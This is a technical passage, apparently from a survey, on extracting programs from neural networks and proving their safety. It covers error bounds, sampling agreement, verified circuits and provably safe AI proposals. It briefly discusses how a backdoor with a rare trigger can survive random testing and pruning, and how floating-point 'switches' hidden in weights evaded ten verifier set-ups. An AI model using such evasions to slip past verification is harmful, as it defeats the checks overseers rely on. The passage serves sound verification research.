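Within this range, the program brakes least at 10 metres, where the force is 0.7, so its margin is 0.2. If the network's output is always within 0.15 of the program's, the network brakes with a force of at least 0.55. If the limit were 0.25, the network might brake with a force of only 0.45, and the proof wouldn't carry over. (For a network that picks the action with the highest score, the winning score could fall by e while the runner-up rises by e, so the lead has to exceed 2e.)

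The limit has to hold at every gap, including untested ones. One way to ensure this is to prove how fast the difference can change. Suppose tests at every 0.1 metres never find a difference above 0.05, and the difference provably changes by at most 0.5 per metre. No gap is more than 0.05 metres from a tested one, so the difference is at most 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.075 everywhere. This takes 101 tests. With ten inputs, an equally fine grid would take 101^10 tests, or about 10^20.

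A limit on how fast a function can change is called a Lipschitz constant. Andric (2025), in *BlockCert*, uses such constants to build an error bound for a whole language model out of bounds for its parts. A transformer is a stack of blocks, each with attention heads and a feed-forward layer. Let ε_i be the most by which a substitute for block i can differ from the original, and let L_i be the block's Lipschitz constant, the most by which it can magnify the distance between two inputs. With n blocks, the whole stack of substitutes differs from the original by at most

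ε_1 · L_2 · L_3 ⋯ L_n + ε_2 · L_3 ⋯ L_n + … + ε_n

An error in an early block passes through all the later ones, and each may magnify it. If two blocks each have an error of 0.01 and the second has a constant of 3, meaning it can at most triple an incoming error, the total error is at most 0.01 × 3 + 0.01 = 0.04. Andric proved the theorem in Lean, a language with a built-in proof checker.

The theorem requires error limits that hold for every input, but Andric measured the errors on only a few prompts. The stress test of TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, used ten prompts with 251 tokens in total. A block could also count as certified if 94% of its outputs were within 0.01 of the original, so the rest could be further off.

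The constants are also very large, ranging from about 160,000 to 600,000 for the five TinyLlama blocks that Andric lists. By the formula, an error of 0.002 in the first of these blocks could grow to about 6 × 10^18 after passing through only the other four. The largest deviation Andric observed in the full model was 2.13. In another test, Andric edited one block so that its output changed by up to 4.26, and the model's final list of numbers changed by up to 42.23. The six later blocks magnified the change roughly tenfold, far less than the constants allow.

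BlockCert also doesn't produce anything shorter than the network. Each substitute is a copy of the block's weights that runs on different code, so the only errors are numerical. For each block, BlockCert produces a file with the measured errors and digital fingerprints of the weights, so anyone can repeat the measurement. A short program in place of a block would have larger errors, and the same formula would magnify them.

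### Agreement on a sample

Without a proof of agreement, one can test the program and the network on random inputs. Suppose they differ on a fraction r of inputs. The chance that n random inputs show no difference is (1 − r)^n, which is about 5% for r = 0.1% and n = 3,000. After 3,000 inputs without a disagreement, one can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. For other sample sizes, this upper limit is roughly 3/n. A single disagreement raises it to about 4.7/n, or 0.16% for 3,000 inputs.

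This limit applies only to inputs from the same distribution as the test inputs. If one input in a billion triggers a backdoor, the network will almost certainly pass 3,000 random tests, but an attacker will choose that input. The test inputs also have to be independent. The 49,189 Breakout states on which the program and network agreed would give a limit of 0.006% if they were independent, but successive positions in a game are closely related.

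If a controller's program and network disagree on 0.1% of decisions, up to 20% of 200-step runs could contain a disagreement. Sampling whole runs measures this per-run rate directly. When the program and network choose the same action at every step, the run goes the same way whichever is in control. If 3,000 random runs contain no disagreement, then with 95% confidence at most 0.1% of all runs contain one, so the network's probability of crashing is within 0.1 percentage points of the program's, however long the runs are.

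Farooq and Iqbal (2026) had to work with much lower agreement in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*. They trained networks to control teams of drones on a 20-by-20 grid. The drones send each other messages and try to reach three targets within 200 steps without colliding. For each drone in a team of five, Farooq and Iqbal extracted a decision tree with about 1,800 questions. The trees chose the same action as the networks in 97.9% of held-out cases. Farooq and Iqbal then used PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, to calculate the probabilities of collisions and other events. The trees met the thresholds for 16 of 18 properties, including a limit of 1% on the probability of a collision.

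To extend the collision result to the networks, Farooq and Iqbal give a worst-case formula. It takes the probability calculated from the trees and adds the number of steps times the disagreement rate:

0.003 + 200 × 0.021 ≈ 4.2

No probability can exceed 1, so the bound is useless, as they point out. For the formula to keep the total under 1%, the disagreement rate would have to be below 0.0035%, or one decision in about 29,000.

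They therefore simulated the original networks for 10,000 runs and compared the results with the calculations:

| Event during a run | Calculated from the trees | Simulated with the networks |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Boundary violation | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Drones always keep their distance | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| At least one target reached | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| All targets reached | 43.8% | 48.2% |
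| Coordinated capture | 82.4% | 86.1% |

The safety figures in the first three rows differ by at most 0.6 points. Farooq and Iqbal say the difference is small because only 7% of the disagreements arose with another drone within two squares. But the simulation measured the networks' collision rate directly and would have given the same result if nobody had extracted a tree, so it didn't carry a proof from the trees to the networks.

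The calculated figures are not strict proofs about the trees either, because Farooq and Iqbal kept the models small by checking the drones two at a time and modelling the others with statistics from 1,000 runs. They estimate that this could shift each pair's collision probability by 0.08 percentage points. A team of seven has 21 pairs, so the errors could add up to 1.68 points. Farooq and Iqbal write that the total would still be well below the 1% limit, but 1.68 points alone exceeds it.

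### A verified circuit in a rebuilt language model

In the preprint *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Neel Somani gets an exact result for part of a language model by asking a narrow question and changing the model. In the quote task, the model has to close a quotation opened in the prompt with the same kind of mark, single or double. The bracket task does the same for square and curly brackets. Only the scores of the two candidate marks count.

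Somani looks for a circuit that performs the task, meaning a part of the network that remains after setting all other connections to zero. The aim is to prove four properties of it:

| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit makes the same choice as a reference program on every prompt in the domain |
| Invariance | Changes to irrelevant parts of a prompt never affect the choice |
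| Edge necessity | For each connection in the circuit, deleting it changes the choice on at least one prompt |
| Robustness | Changing every number in the circuit's final list by up to ε never affects the choice |

Robustness covers infinitely many changes, so the proof bounds their effect on the scores. Each candidate's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final list. Suppose the list has three numbers, the two candidates' weights for them differ by 2, −1 and 0.5, and the right candidate leads by 0.07. Changing each number by up to ε can cut the lead by at most (2 + 1 + 0.5)ε, so the choice stays the same as long as ε is below 0.02.

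Somani first proved all four properties for circuits in a transformer with about 8,000 parameters, where each task had 128 possible inputs. For a retrained network with the same design, however, the method could neither prove robustness nor find a violation. The network's normalisation step caused this problem because it splits into cases, and removing the step solved it.

Leaving out normalisation also reduced the number of logical statements needed to describe the circuit to a solver. For the same layout, each connection in the quote circuit required about 113,000 statements with normalisation and about 66,000 without it. A version with programs in place of attention heads required about 31,000, but its layout was different, so that comparison is rougher.

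Somani also tried leaving the network unchanged and training a small ReLU network, a surrogate, to copy the circuit over a bounded set of inputs. A solver then compares a proposed program with the copy. If the copy matches the circuit and the program matches the copy on every input in the set, the program matches the circuit there too. For brackets, the solver proved that the program matches the copy on every input in the set. For quotes, the program had agreed with every example used to select it, but the solver found a three-token input (`!`, `"`, `!`) for which the circuit and its copy give a single quote and the program gives a double quote.

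For the main result, Somani built programs into the network. A program head uses fixed rules about tokens and positions to choose which positions to attend to, while the rest of the head stays neural. This removes the products in ordinary attention scores that are hard for a solver to handle. For any given prompt, the chosen positions are fixed and the head acts on them linearly.

Installing a program doesn't ensure the network will use it. After Somani retrained the small model to recover its performance, deleting the program had little effect because the model had learned to do the task without it. Training that penalised this shifted the task to another head, so Somani replaced that head too.

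The same problem was worse in a model the size of the smallest GPT-2. After long retraining, the model answered all 1,280 prompts correctly, but deleting both installed programs didn't change any of its choices. An audit showed that the model already had another way of doing most of the task before the programs were installed, because deleting the two original heads had left 1,256 of the 1,280 answers right. Retraining extended that method to the other 24 prompts.

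Somani then froze all the other weights and trained only the matrices attached to the programs. These matrices contribute nothing when the programs are deleted, so this training couldn't create a new way around them. The model again got all 1,280 prompts right, and a new search found a circuit with just three connections and one program:

embedding → first feed-forward layer → program head → scores

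The circuit has all four properties over the 1,280 prompts, and the check took 67 seconds. Deleting any one of the connections changes the choice on 640 prompts. The choices stay the same when every number in the final list changes by up to 0.015.

This is an exact result about a rebuilt model. Somani had replaced the standard attention formula and activation function with piecewise-linear ones, removed normalisation, and installed and calibrated the programs, so the proof doesn't show that the original heads followed these rules. Even in the rebuilt model, deleting the programs leaves 1,256 answers right, so 98% of the model's correct answers on these prompts don't depend on the verified circuit. Somani also used the same 1,280 prompts to choose and calibrate the programs, and reports a counterexample outside them.

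The bracket task shows why Somani resorted to building a circuit. A search of the model without installed programs found a bracket circuit that was right on all 256 prompts used in the search but on only 247 of 256 new ones. A second search, with 512 prompts, found a circuit that was right on 255 of 256 new ones. A third, with 768 prompts, found one that was right on all 512 new ones, but only by keeping all 144 of the model's attention heads. Even that result isn't a proof, and by the 3/n rule it leaves room for an error rate of up to 0.6%. Brackets require the same simple algorithm as quotes, yet this circuit needed every head, so a short program for a task doesn't imply that a network carries it out in a small, separate part.

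### Using a program to shorten a proof about the network

An extracted program can help even if it doesn't match the network exactly. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) prove statements about the network itself and use their understanding of its algorithm to decide which cases they can skip. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no feed-forward layer, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The transformers do this by attending mostly to the largest number and copying it. On average, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it.

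Running a network on all 64^4 possible lists, about 17 million, gives its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%, but takes about 2^47 arithmetic operations. A shorter proof uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. Each list has a set of simpler lists, made from the same numbers, with the same largest number, the same last number and at most one other value. If the network is right on all of these, it must also be right on the original list, because its output there is a kind of blend of its outputs on the simpler ones. Checking only the simpler lists takes about 2^25 operations, four million times fewer, and guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3% on average.

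Still shorter proofs take about 2^21 operations, but the guarantee drops to 70% or less. They save time by considering parts of the network separately and assuming the worst case for each. Suppose two parts add 5 and −2 to the right answer's lead on one input, and −2 and 5 on another, so the lead is 3 both times. A proof that combines the worst value of each part gets −4, so it can't confirm either answer.

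The savings grow with the length of the list. For lists of 20 numbers, running the network on every list would take about 2^148 operations. The proof based on simpler lists took under two minutes and guaranteed 88.4% accuracy.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that the method can also be used to grade explanations of a network. A more accurate explanation allows a tighter guarantee, and a simpler one allows a shorter proof. If a program describes the network imperfectly, the guarantee is weaker but still valid, whereas a proof of exact equivalence fails if the two disagree even once.

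A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy is still weak for safety, because it allows the network to be wrong on up to 790,000 of the 17 million lists. Proving a property that must never fail would require checking those lists separately. In larger networks, worst-case errors also compound, as they do in BlockCert. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices in a row, these errors grew until the guarantee was worthless, even though the actual error was small. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice.

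### Exact arithmetic and real hardware

Most of these proofs ignore rounding, so they need a further step to apply to the code that runs. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, for example, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1.

An attacker can use this gap. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, efficiently found inputs that disproved a verifier's claims about a trained network. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built sums like the one above into a classifier of handwritten digits as hidden switches. With the same weights, one version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. None of the ten verifier set-ups they tested detected this switch.

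Another switch depended on the order of addition. On a graphics processor, the classifier labelled 98.11% of images correctly when it handled ten at a time and 0.11% when it handled them one by one. The verifiers caught this switch, but all ten set-ups missed a harder version.

Rounding seems to matter much less when nobody has tampered with the weights. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined a tool that certifies when small changes to an image can't alter a network's answer. The tool's code has a machine-checked proof, but the proof assumes that the network computes without rounding. Murray searched for pairs of images that would disprove the tool's certificates for three ordinary image classifiers at the usual sizes of change, and found none.

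Murray then added a constant of at least a million to every unit in each classifier's last hidden layer and subtracted its effect in the next layer. The two steps almost perfectly cancel in exact arithmetic, so the tool issued nearly the same certificates as before. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, rounding errors on the huge intermediate numbers swamped the real signal. The classifiers lost less than two points of accuracy, but the search now found 24, 204 and 370 false certificates.

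Murray's new tool bounds how far rounding can move the network's outputs and requires that much extra margin before it issues a certificate. The same correction works for an extracted program. In the braking example, suppose the exact network is within 0.15 of the program and rounding moves the network's output by at most 0.01. The program's margin must then exceed 0.16, so its margin of 0.2 is enough.

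Somani's circuit lacks a proof of this kind. The verification used exact fractions exported from the network, and the resulting scores differed from those of the running code by at most about 10^−8. This difference is much smaller than the changes the circuit can tolerate, but it is a measurement and doesn't cover all hardware. Gross and colleagues leave the rounding step to future work.

If the order of addition can vary between runs, a proof has to cover every possible order. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is computationally intractable in general. An operator can avoid the problem by fixing the hardware, the precision and the order of operations, so that the network always gives the same output for the same input. If the domain is small, the operator can then prove that the program matches the deployed network by comparing the two on every input in that exact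 set-up.

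## How much accuracy the program loses

Extracting a program can cost accuracy in three ways. The program may lose task accuracy, it may disagree with the network, or the search may find no acceptable program at all. A method's coverage is the share of networks for which it finds one. Papers tend to emphasise one of these, and they differ in which:

| Method | Reported figure | What it measures |
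|---|---|---|
| VIPER, half-cheetah tree | 4% less reward than the network | Task performance |
| Discrete Transformer | Accuracy of 1.00 on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks | Task accuracy |
| Trees for drone teams | Same action in 97.9% of cases | Agreement |
| Attention-head programs, Llama-3B | 79% mean overlap | Agreement |
| MIPS | 32 of 62 tasks solved | Coverage |
| D-RASP | Programs found for 17 of 28 tasks | Coverage |

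The table's figures aren't comparable across methods because they measure different things. MIPS succeeded on 32 of 62 tasks, and each of those 32 programs got every test answer right. The drone's decision tree matches its network on 97.9% of steps, so it departs from the network about four times in a 200-step run.

An average over successful extractions also doesn't show how many networks a method failed on. Suppose one method finds exact programs for five of ten networks and nothing for the rest, while another finds a program for each of the ten, all with 90% agreement. The first method's mean agreement is 100% if only its successes count. If an analyst filled its five gaps with programs that always give the same answer and match the network 60% of the time, its mean would drop to 80%.

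### Agreement against length

A longer program can usually match a network more closely, so a plot of the best agreement found at each length is more informative than any single point. A steep rise suggests that the added lines capture a real part of what the network does, while a long, slow climb suggests that each new line handles only a few special cases. If agreement stays low until the program is nearly as large as the network, the search has found no short program in the chosen language that matches the network closely.

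Suppose a network controls whether a warehouse cart brakes or drives on, and a search has produced three decision trees that imitate it. The test set contains 10,000 situations. A person is within one metre in 200 of them, and the network brakes in all 200. The network's task accuracy is 96%.

| Program | Leaves | Agreement | Task accuracy | Disagreements with a person within one metre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
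| Always drive on | 1 | 88% | 87% | 200 of 200 |
| Tree A | 4 | 92% | 89% | 0 of 200 |
| Tree B | 8 | 98% | 95% | 40 of 200 |
| Tree C | 40 | 99% | 96% | 30 of 200 |

Several rules exist for choosing a point on the curve, and they give different results here. Huang and colleagues take the shortest program with at least 90% agreement, which here is tree A. However, a program that ignores its input falls only two points short of that threshold.

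In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) look for the step where added length helps most, measured as the drop in the logarithm of the error divided by the added complexity. Going from one leaf to four cuts disagreement from 12% to 8%, which gives ln(12/8)/3 = 0.14. Tree B adds four more leaves and cuts disagreement to 2%, which gives ln(8/2)/4 = 0.35. Tree C adds another 32 and cuts it to 1%, which gives only ln(2/1)/32 = 0.02, so tree B is the best choice by this measure.

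The third option is to minimise disagreement plus λ times the number of leaves. Tree B is best for λ between about 0.0003 and 0.014. Below that range tree C is best, and above it the one-leaf program that always drives on is best. An exact search with this kind of penalty would never return tree A, whatever the value of λ, because tree A lies above the straight line from the one-leaf program to tree B on a plot of disagreement against leaves. At four leaves, the line is at 7.7% and tree A is at 8%.

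Yet tree A is the only one that matches the network whenever a person is close. Those situations make up 2% of the test set, so a search that counts all disagreements equally gains more by using its leaves elsewhere. An engineer who replaced the network with tree C would keep its task accuracy and get a cart that drives on in 30 of 200 situations with a person within a metre. Tree A brakes too often, which costs seven points of accuracy, but it is the best starting point for a proof about people. (Even for tree A, 200 cases without a disagreement only show, with 95% confidence, that the rate in such situations is below about 1.5%.)

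The choice also depends on how length is measured. Baig and Gillani (2026), in *Symmetry-Constrained Language-Guided Program Synthesis for Discovering Governing Equations*, count the bits needed to write a formula down. They fit formulas to measurements rather than to a network, but the same count works for both. With their settings, a fitted constant takes log₂(10/10⁻⁶), or about 23 bits, while a choice among nine operations takes about 3. A line count doesn't reflect this difference, just as it doesn't reflect the size of D-RASP's large tables.

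Whichever rule an analyst uses to choose a program, they should measure its final accuracy on inputs that weren't used to choose it. Picking the best of many programs on one test set favours those that happened to do well on that set.

### Why averages mislead

Suppose a program and a network agree on 99% of positions in a text, and an answer has 100 positions. If disagreements are independent, the two give the same complete answer with probability

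0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

Complete answers would match 99% of the time only if agreement per position were about 99.99%.

Disagreements are often not independent, so the true share of complete answers that match could be much higher or lower. With 99% agreement per position, answers of 100 positions contain one disagreement on average. No complete answer matches if each contains exactly one disagreement, but up to 99% match if the disagreements all fall in the same few answers. The average per position is the same in both cases, so researchers have to measure complete answers directly, as Huang and colleagues do.

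The Discrete Transformer's program for binary addition has a task accuracy of 0.99 on lists of ten bits. If that is the accuracy per bit and errors are independent, about 90% of complete sums are right.

Averaging over inputs can hide errors, just as averaging over positions can. If a hazard occurs in 0.5% of test inputs, a program can disagree with the network on every one of them and still agree on 99.5% of the test set. Reporting agreement on hazardous inputs separately, as in the last column of the cart table, exposes these errors if the test set includes enough of those inputs for the figure to be informative.

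### Where the loss comes from

Disagreements have different causes, and the pattern they form often indicates which one is at work:

| Source of loss | Symptom | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The language is too poor for the function | Agreement levels off, or creeps up only as the program becomes very long | Add an operation to the language and search again |
| The method rounded continuous values | The program is right on small or short inputs and fails beyond some size | Put the unrounded values back |
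| The method pruned minor effects | Disagreements are rare and involve close decisions or one unusual kind of input | Restore the pruned parts one at a time |
| The inputs have no named features | The program tests single pixels, grows very long and fails when an image shifts slightly | Supply named quantities from a separate detector |
| The search missed a better program | Repeated searches give programs of different quality | Search for longer, or fit parts of the network separately |

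Pruning is the most worrying of these for safety. Suppose a connection in a network changes the output on one input in 10,000. Removing it adds 0.0001 to the disagreement, so the search removes it whenever the penalty per connection, λ, is above 0.0001. The search would drop a backdoor with a similarly rare trigger for the same reason, and the agreement figure would hardly change.

Missing features can also distort a figure without any visible sign. VIPER's tree for Atari Pong didn't have to find the ball in an image, so its perfect score doesn't count any errors that a program for finding the ball would make.

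### How studies select their successes

Some of the loss goes unmeasured because of how the test tasks were chosen. MIPS's benchmark contains only tasks that its networks learned perfectly, and Zhang and colleagues drew on it but left out tasks that their symbolic regression couldn't express, such as recognising a palindrome. Choosing tasks this way makes sense for testing whether extraction works under good conditions. But leaving out the inexpressible tasks removes the first cause in the table above, a language that is too poor, so Zhang and colleagues' results don't measure how often that problem would arise in practice.

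Reporting the best of many attempts also makes a method look more reliable. If one training run in five produces a network with an extractable program, the chance that at least one of ten runs does is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. For each task, Huang and colleagues trained networks of various sizes and kept the one that generalised best to longer inputs. Their result of 17 out of 28 therefore describes selected networks, whereas an engineer who needs to analyse a particular network can't choose a different one.

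The order in which a study replaces parts can have a similar effect. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* replaced the best-fitting heads first, so its perplexity figure for 25% of heads applies to the easiest quarter and may be a poor estimate for a random quarter.

Success thresholds reduce a gradual loss of accuracy to pass or fail. Under a 90% threshold, a program with 89% agreement fails, and one with 90% counts the same as an exact copy. Huang and colleagues write that they chose their threshold "based on common sense". The shortest program that passes also tends to be near the threshold, since further pruning usually lowers agreement.

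Two methods in the same comparison can be held to different thresholds. Zhang and colleagues report partial scores for the Discrete Transformer, such as 0.98 on balanced parentheses, but they mark MIPS as failing any task where it scored below 1.00, so its near misses look the same as complete failures.

### A formula that outperformed its network

A program can also be more accurate than the network it came from. Cranmer and colleagues found an example in a simulation of dark matter, which gathers in clumps called halos. They trained a network to predict how much denser than average the matter around each halo is, using data on 215,854 halos and their neighbours.

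They used a graph network, which divides the calculation into parts. One small network receives a pair of neighbouring halos and outputs a list of numbers called a message. The graph network adds up the messages from all of a halo's neighbours, and a second small network turns the total into a prediction. A training penalty pushed the messages to be simple, and by the end of training only one number in each message carried information.

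Cranmer and colleagues then ran symbolic regression on each small network separately. If each requires a search through a billion formulas, this means two billion candidates in total, compared with 10^18 for a search over both at once. The result was

density = C₁ + e / (C₂ + C₃ · mass of the halo)

where e is a sum over neighbours. Heavier neighbours add more to it and distant ones add less. The complete formula has seven constants. On the full data its average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand.

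To test generalisation, they removed the densest 20% of halos, trained a new network on the rest and extracted a formula from it. The new formula had the same form as before.

| | Average error on the training halos | Average error on the densest halos |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Extracted formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The formula's error was 28% higher than the network's on familiar halos and 37% lower on unfamiliar ones. The formula probably did better on unfamiliar halos because its fixed form and seven constants left little room to fit quirks of the training data. The result comes from one simulation and one way of dividing the halos, so it shows that a formula can generalise better than a network, but not how often this happens.

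The comparison measures the formula's accuracy, not its agreement with the network. After extracting the formula, Cranmer and colleagues refitted its constants to the original data, which can make its predictions differ more from the network's. Given the errors in the table, the two sets of predictions must differ on average by at least 0.142 − 0.089 = 0.053 on the densest halos and 0.018 on the training halos. An astronomer would welcome the more accurate formula, but it would most mislead an auditor trying to predict the network's output on the halos where the network is least accurate.

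The simplicity penalty also worked for some forces and not others. In a separate test, Cranmer and colleagues trained graph networks on particles that obey known forces and checked whether the messages matched those forces. The messages hardly matched with ordinary training. With the penalty, they matched nearly perfectly for springs and two kinds of gravity-like force, but almost not at all for charged particles. When each message was limited to as many numbers as the space had dimensions (two or three), the messages closely matched all of the forces.

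### Do programs generalise better than networks?

Verma and colleagues' driving programs finished races on unfamiliar tracks where the networks crashed. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced PROPEL, reports that networks also crashed significantly more often than programs on new tracks, with decision trees in between. Results like these led many researchers to conclude that programs generalise better than networks.

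Rajabpour, Aghakasiri, Zilles and Lelis dispute the evidence for this in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*. They suspected that the programs coped with new tracks because they drove more slowly. To test this, they trained networks with a more cautious reward that gives half as much credit for speed along the track. The programs' times and the original networks' times come from Verma and colleagues:

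| Track | Program | Network, original reward | Networks, cautious reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48, 10 of 13 finished |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54, 9 of 13 finished |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13, 4 of 4 finished |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46, 4 of 4 finished |

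The cautious networks show that the original crashes were not inevitable for a neural policy. On Aalborg, they drove faster than the program and still generalised every time. But on G-Track-1, the program was 16 seconds faster than the cautious networks and finished both new tracks in all three trials, so slow driving can't fully explain why the program generalised.

The success rates also exclude the many networks that failed to learn their first track. Only 13 of 30 learned to complete a lap of G-Track-1, and only 4 of 15 learned to complete one of Aalborg. Of all the networks that Rajabpour and colleagues trained, about a third in the first group and 27% in the second finished each of the new tracks. This fits their claim that networks can generalise, but training one that does still takes several attempts.

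In Karel, a grid world with a programmable robot, the difference came partly from the information each policy received. Earlier studies had compared programs that sense only neighbouring squares with networks that receive the whole grid, or with more complex networks with memory. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network the same local view as the programs, plus its last action. The last action matters because a robot going up a staircase can have the same view as one going down.

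They trained this network on grids of at most 12 by 12 squares and tested it on grids of 100 by 100. It scored perfectly on four of the five tasks, while the programs found by LEAPS scored perfectly on two. Both failed almost completely on the fifth task, which involves collecting markers across the grid. A small set of relevant inputs therefore seems to explain much of the advantage that earlier studies attributed to programs.

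On a parking task, whether state machines or networks did better depends on the statistic used. The policies had to leave a parking space tighter than any in training. Two of 30 state machines succeeded from all 100 starting positions, and none of 15 networks did. But the average success rate was 16% for the state machines and 18% for the networks. State machines are therefore preferable for someone who can train many policies and test each one, but there is little reason to prefer either kind when training only one.

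Rajabpour and colleagues still expect programs to have an advantage on problems that need a data structure such as a queue. They tested this on mazes with few walls, where a robot can't rely on following a wall. A language model wrote a breadth-first search, which explores outward from the start and keeps a queue of squares to visit. This program solved mazes of 20 by 20 and 100 by 100 squares, while the networks averaged about 0.1 out of 1 on each. But, as they acknowledge, the program is allowed to jump from any square to any other, so it is less restricted than the networks. Its result also comes from a single run.

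### Is the trade-off real?

Ciatto and colleagues write that experts have observed that more interpretable models tend to predict less well. They present extraction as a way around this trade-off. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that people often assume the trade-off without evidence. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she writes that simple models often predict about as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful, well-prepared features.

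One of her examples is predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again. A short list of rules about age, sex and previous offences is about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary score that some American courts use. She also gives a general reason to expect such cases. When many different models fit a dataset almost equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple.

Rudin objects to extraction because the extracted program misdescribes the network on some inputs unless it copies the network perfectly, in which case the network is unnecessary. She therefore recommends training a readable model from the start.

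Limiting the choice of models can't improve the best accuracy available, but the best simple model may be as accurate as the best complex one, and training on limited data may not find the best complex one. Cranmer and colleagues' formula was more accurate than their network on unfamiliar halos, even though the network was more flexible.

A stronger reply is that Rudin's clearest examples are tables with named columns, whereas pixels have no useful names. Ciatto and colleagues point out that even decision trees become hard to read as problems get more complex. In the handwritten-digit test described earlier, comparing each image with an average digit was much less accurate than using a trained network. For images, Rudin proposes networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples. People may find these networks' decisions easier to follow, but the comparison still relies on a neural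 network, so a proof about it faces the usual difficulties.

The network can also help an engineer find a simple model, even if the engineer then discards the network. TREPAN's trees were more accurate than those C4.5 learned directly from the data, and Verma and colleagues' search did far worse without a network to guide it. Rudin could answer that C4.5 chooses one question at a time without looking ahead, and that a better search might find an equally good tree without a network.

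The practical way to test whether training a network first is worth the effort is to search for a readable program directly from the data and compare it with the extracted one. On the MIPS benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo did roughly this kind of direct search and solved almost as many tasks as extraction did. The 13 tasks that only MIPS solved are the benchmark's best evidence for training a network first.

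## Whether large networks have programs short enough to verify

Researchers have extracted complete programs only from networks that are tiny compared with today's language models. Those who proposed proving properties of such programs had much larger networks in mind.

### What the proponents want

In 2018 Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, proposed building tools that write out a trained network's algorithm as human-readable pseudocode, a goal he called mechanistic transparency. The pseudocode could contain large steps such as "sort" or "detect cats", as long as each had pseudocode of its own. This breakdown would continue until a person could work through each remaining piece with pen and paper within an hour. The reassembled pieces would have to form the original network, or one so similar that the differences don't matter. To be safe, Filan suggested deploying the reconstructed version.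 He expected that some steps, such as recognising a laptop in a picture, would be hard to break down this way, but the pseudocode would at least show where they occur and what the rest of the network uses them for.

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that powerful hardware run only proof-carrying code, software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a specification. People would control the specification. Neural networks would discover algorithms and knowledge, AI tools would rewrite these as ordinary code, and the networks would generally not be deployed. A language model could write the code directly, or interpretability tools could extract it from a network. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that a system able to write down everything it knows might need to be as intelligent as a person, which would make extraction the safer route. Their best example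 is the binary adder that MIPS extracted, which Tegmark calls a toy example in his talk *Provably Safe AI*.

They expect no loss of performance, because they think networks are better than ordinary code only at learning. Training can improve a network by small adjustments, while a search over Python programs has to jump from one program to another. Once training has found a good algorithm, ordinary code should run it just as well. That is reasonable if the code reproduces the network, but Verma and colleagues' driving programs didn't reproduce theirs, and they drove more slowly.

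Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that every true safety property has a proof. A computer has finitely many states, so if no proof exists, there must be some way to violate the property. But the proof may be impossibly long. A device with only 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10^90 states, and some programs may have no proof much shorter than a check of every state.

Both men also helped write a broader proposal that depends much less on extraction. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) calls for a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on it are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI system meets the specification in that model. The system can remain an unreadable network as long as the verifier can produce this proof, for example by checking each output before anyone acts on it. Extraction appears only as a "complementary approach",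 in which verified software replaces a network or its key modules. The framework could therefore still work even if large networks have no short programs.

### The counting argument

A network that has memorised a lot of irregular information can't have a short program. Suppose it has memorised N coin flips and can report any of them on request. There are 2^N possible sequences of flips, but fewer than 2^(N−20) programs shorter than N − 20 bits, and each program gives only one sequence of answers. Fewer than one sequence in a million therefore has a program that short. For nearly every sequence, the shortest program is about as long as the list of flips.

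Allowing some disagreement doesn't help much. If the program may be wrong on a share ε of the flips, it still needs about

N · (1 − H(ε)) bits, where H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

With 99% agreement, this is 92% of the original length. With 90% agreement, it is still 53%.

A more realistic example is a network that has memorised a random seven-digit phone number for each of a million people. Each number contains log₂(10^7), or about 23.3 bits, so the whole directory contains about 23 million bits, or 2.9 megabytes. At 40 characters per line, a program that gets every number right needs about 73,000 lines. Nearly all of them are data, since looking up a name takes only a line or two.

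This argument applies only to information that no shorter rule can generate, so it largely excludes algorithms, whose answers depend on one another. A table of the sums of every pair of 10-bit numbers contains about 10 million bits, but the extracted adder reproduces the whole table in seven lines.

The number of weights in a network puts an upper limit on the length of the shortest program that matches it exactly. A billion 16-bit weights take up 2 gigabytes, and this file, together with the code that runs it, is already such a program, but there could be a far shorter one. Language models certainly store many irregular facts, such as names, dates and spellings, which any exact program would also have to contain. It is much less clear whether their skill at judging an argument or recognising a face follows from a few rules or from millions of small exceptions.

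### Keeping the knowledge as data

One reply is to leave the knowledge in a table and extract only the procedure that uses it. Suppose the phone directory also records which numbers are private:

```
def answer(name):
    number, private = directory[name]
    return "withheld" if private else number
```

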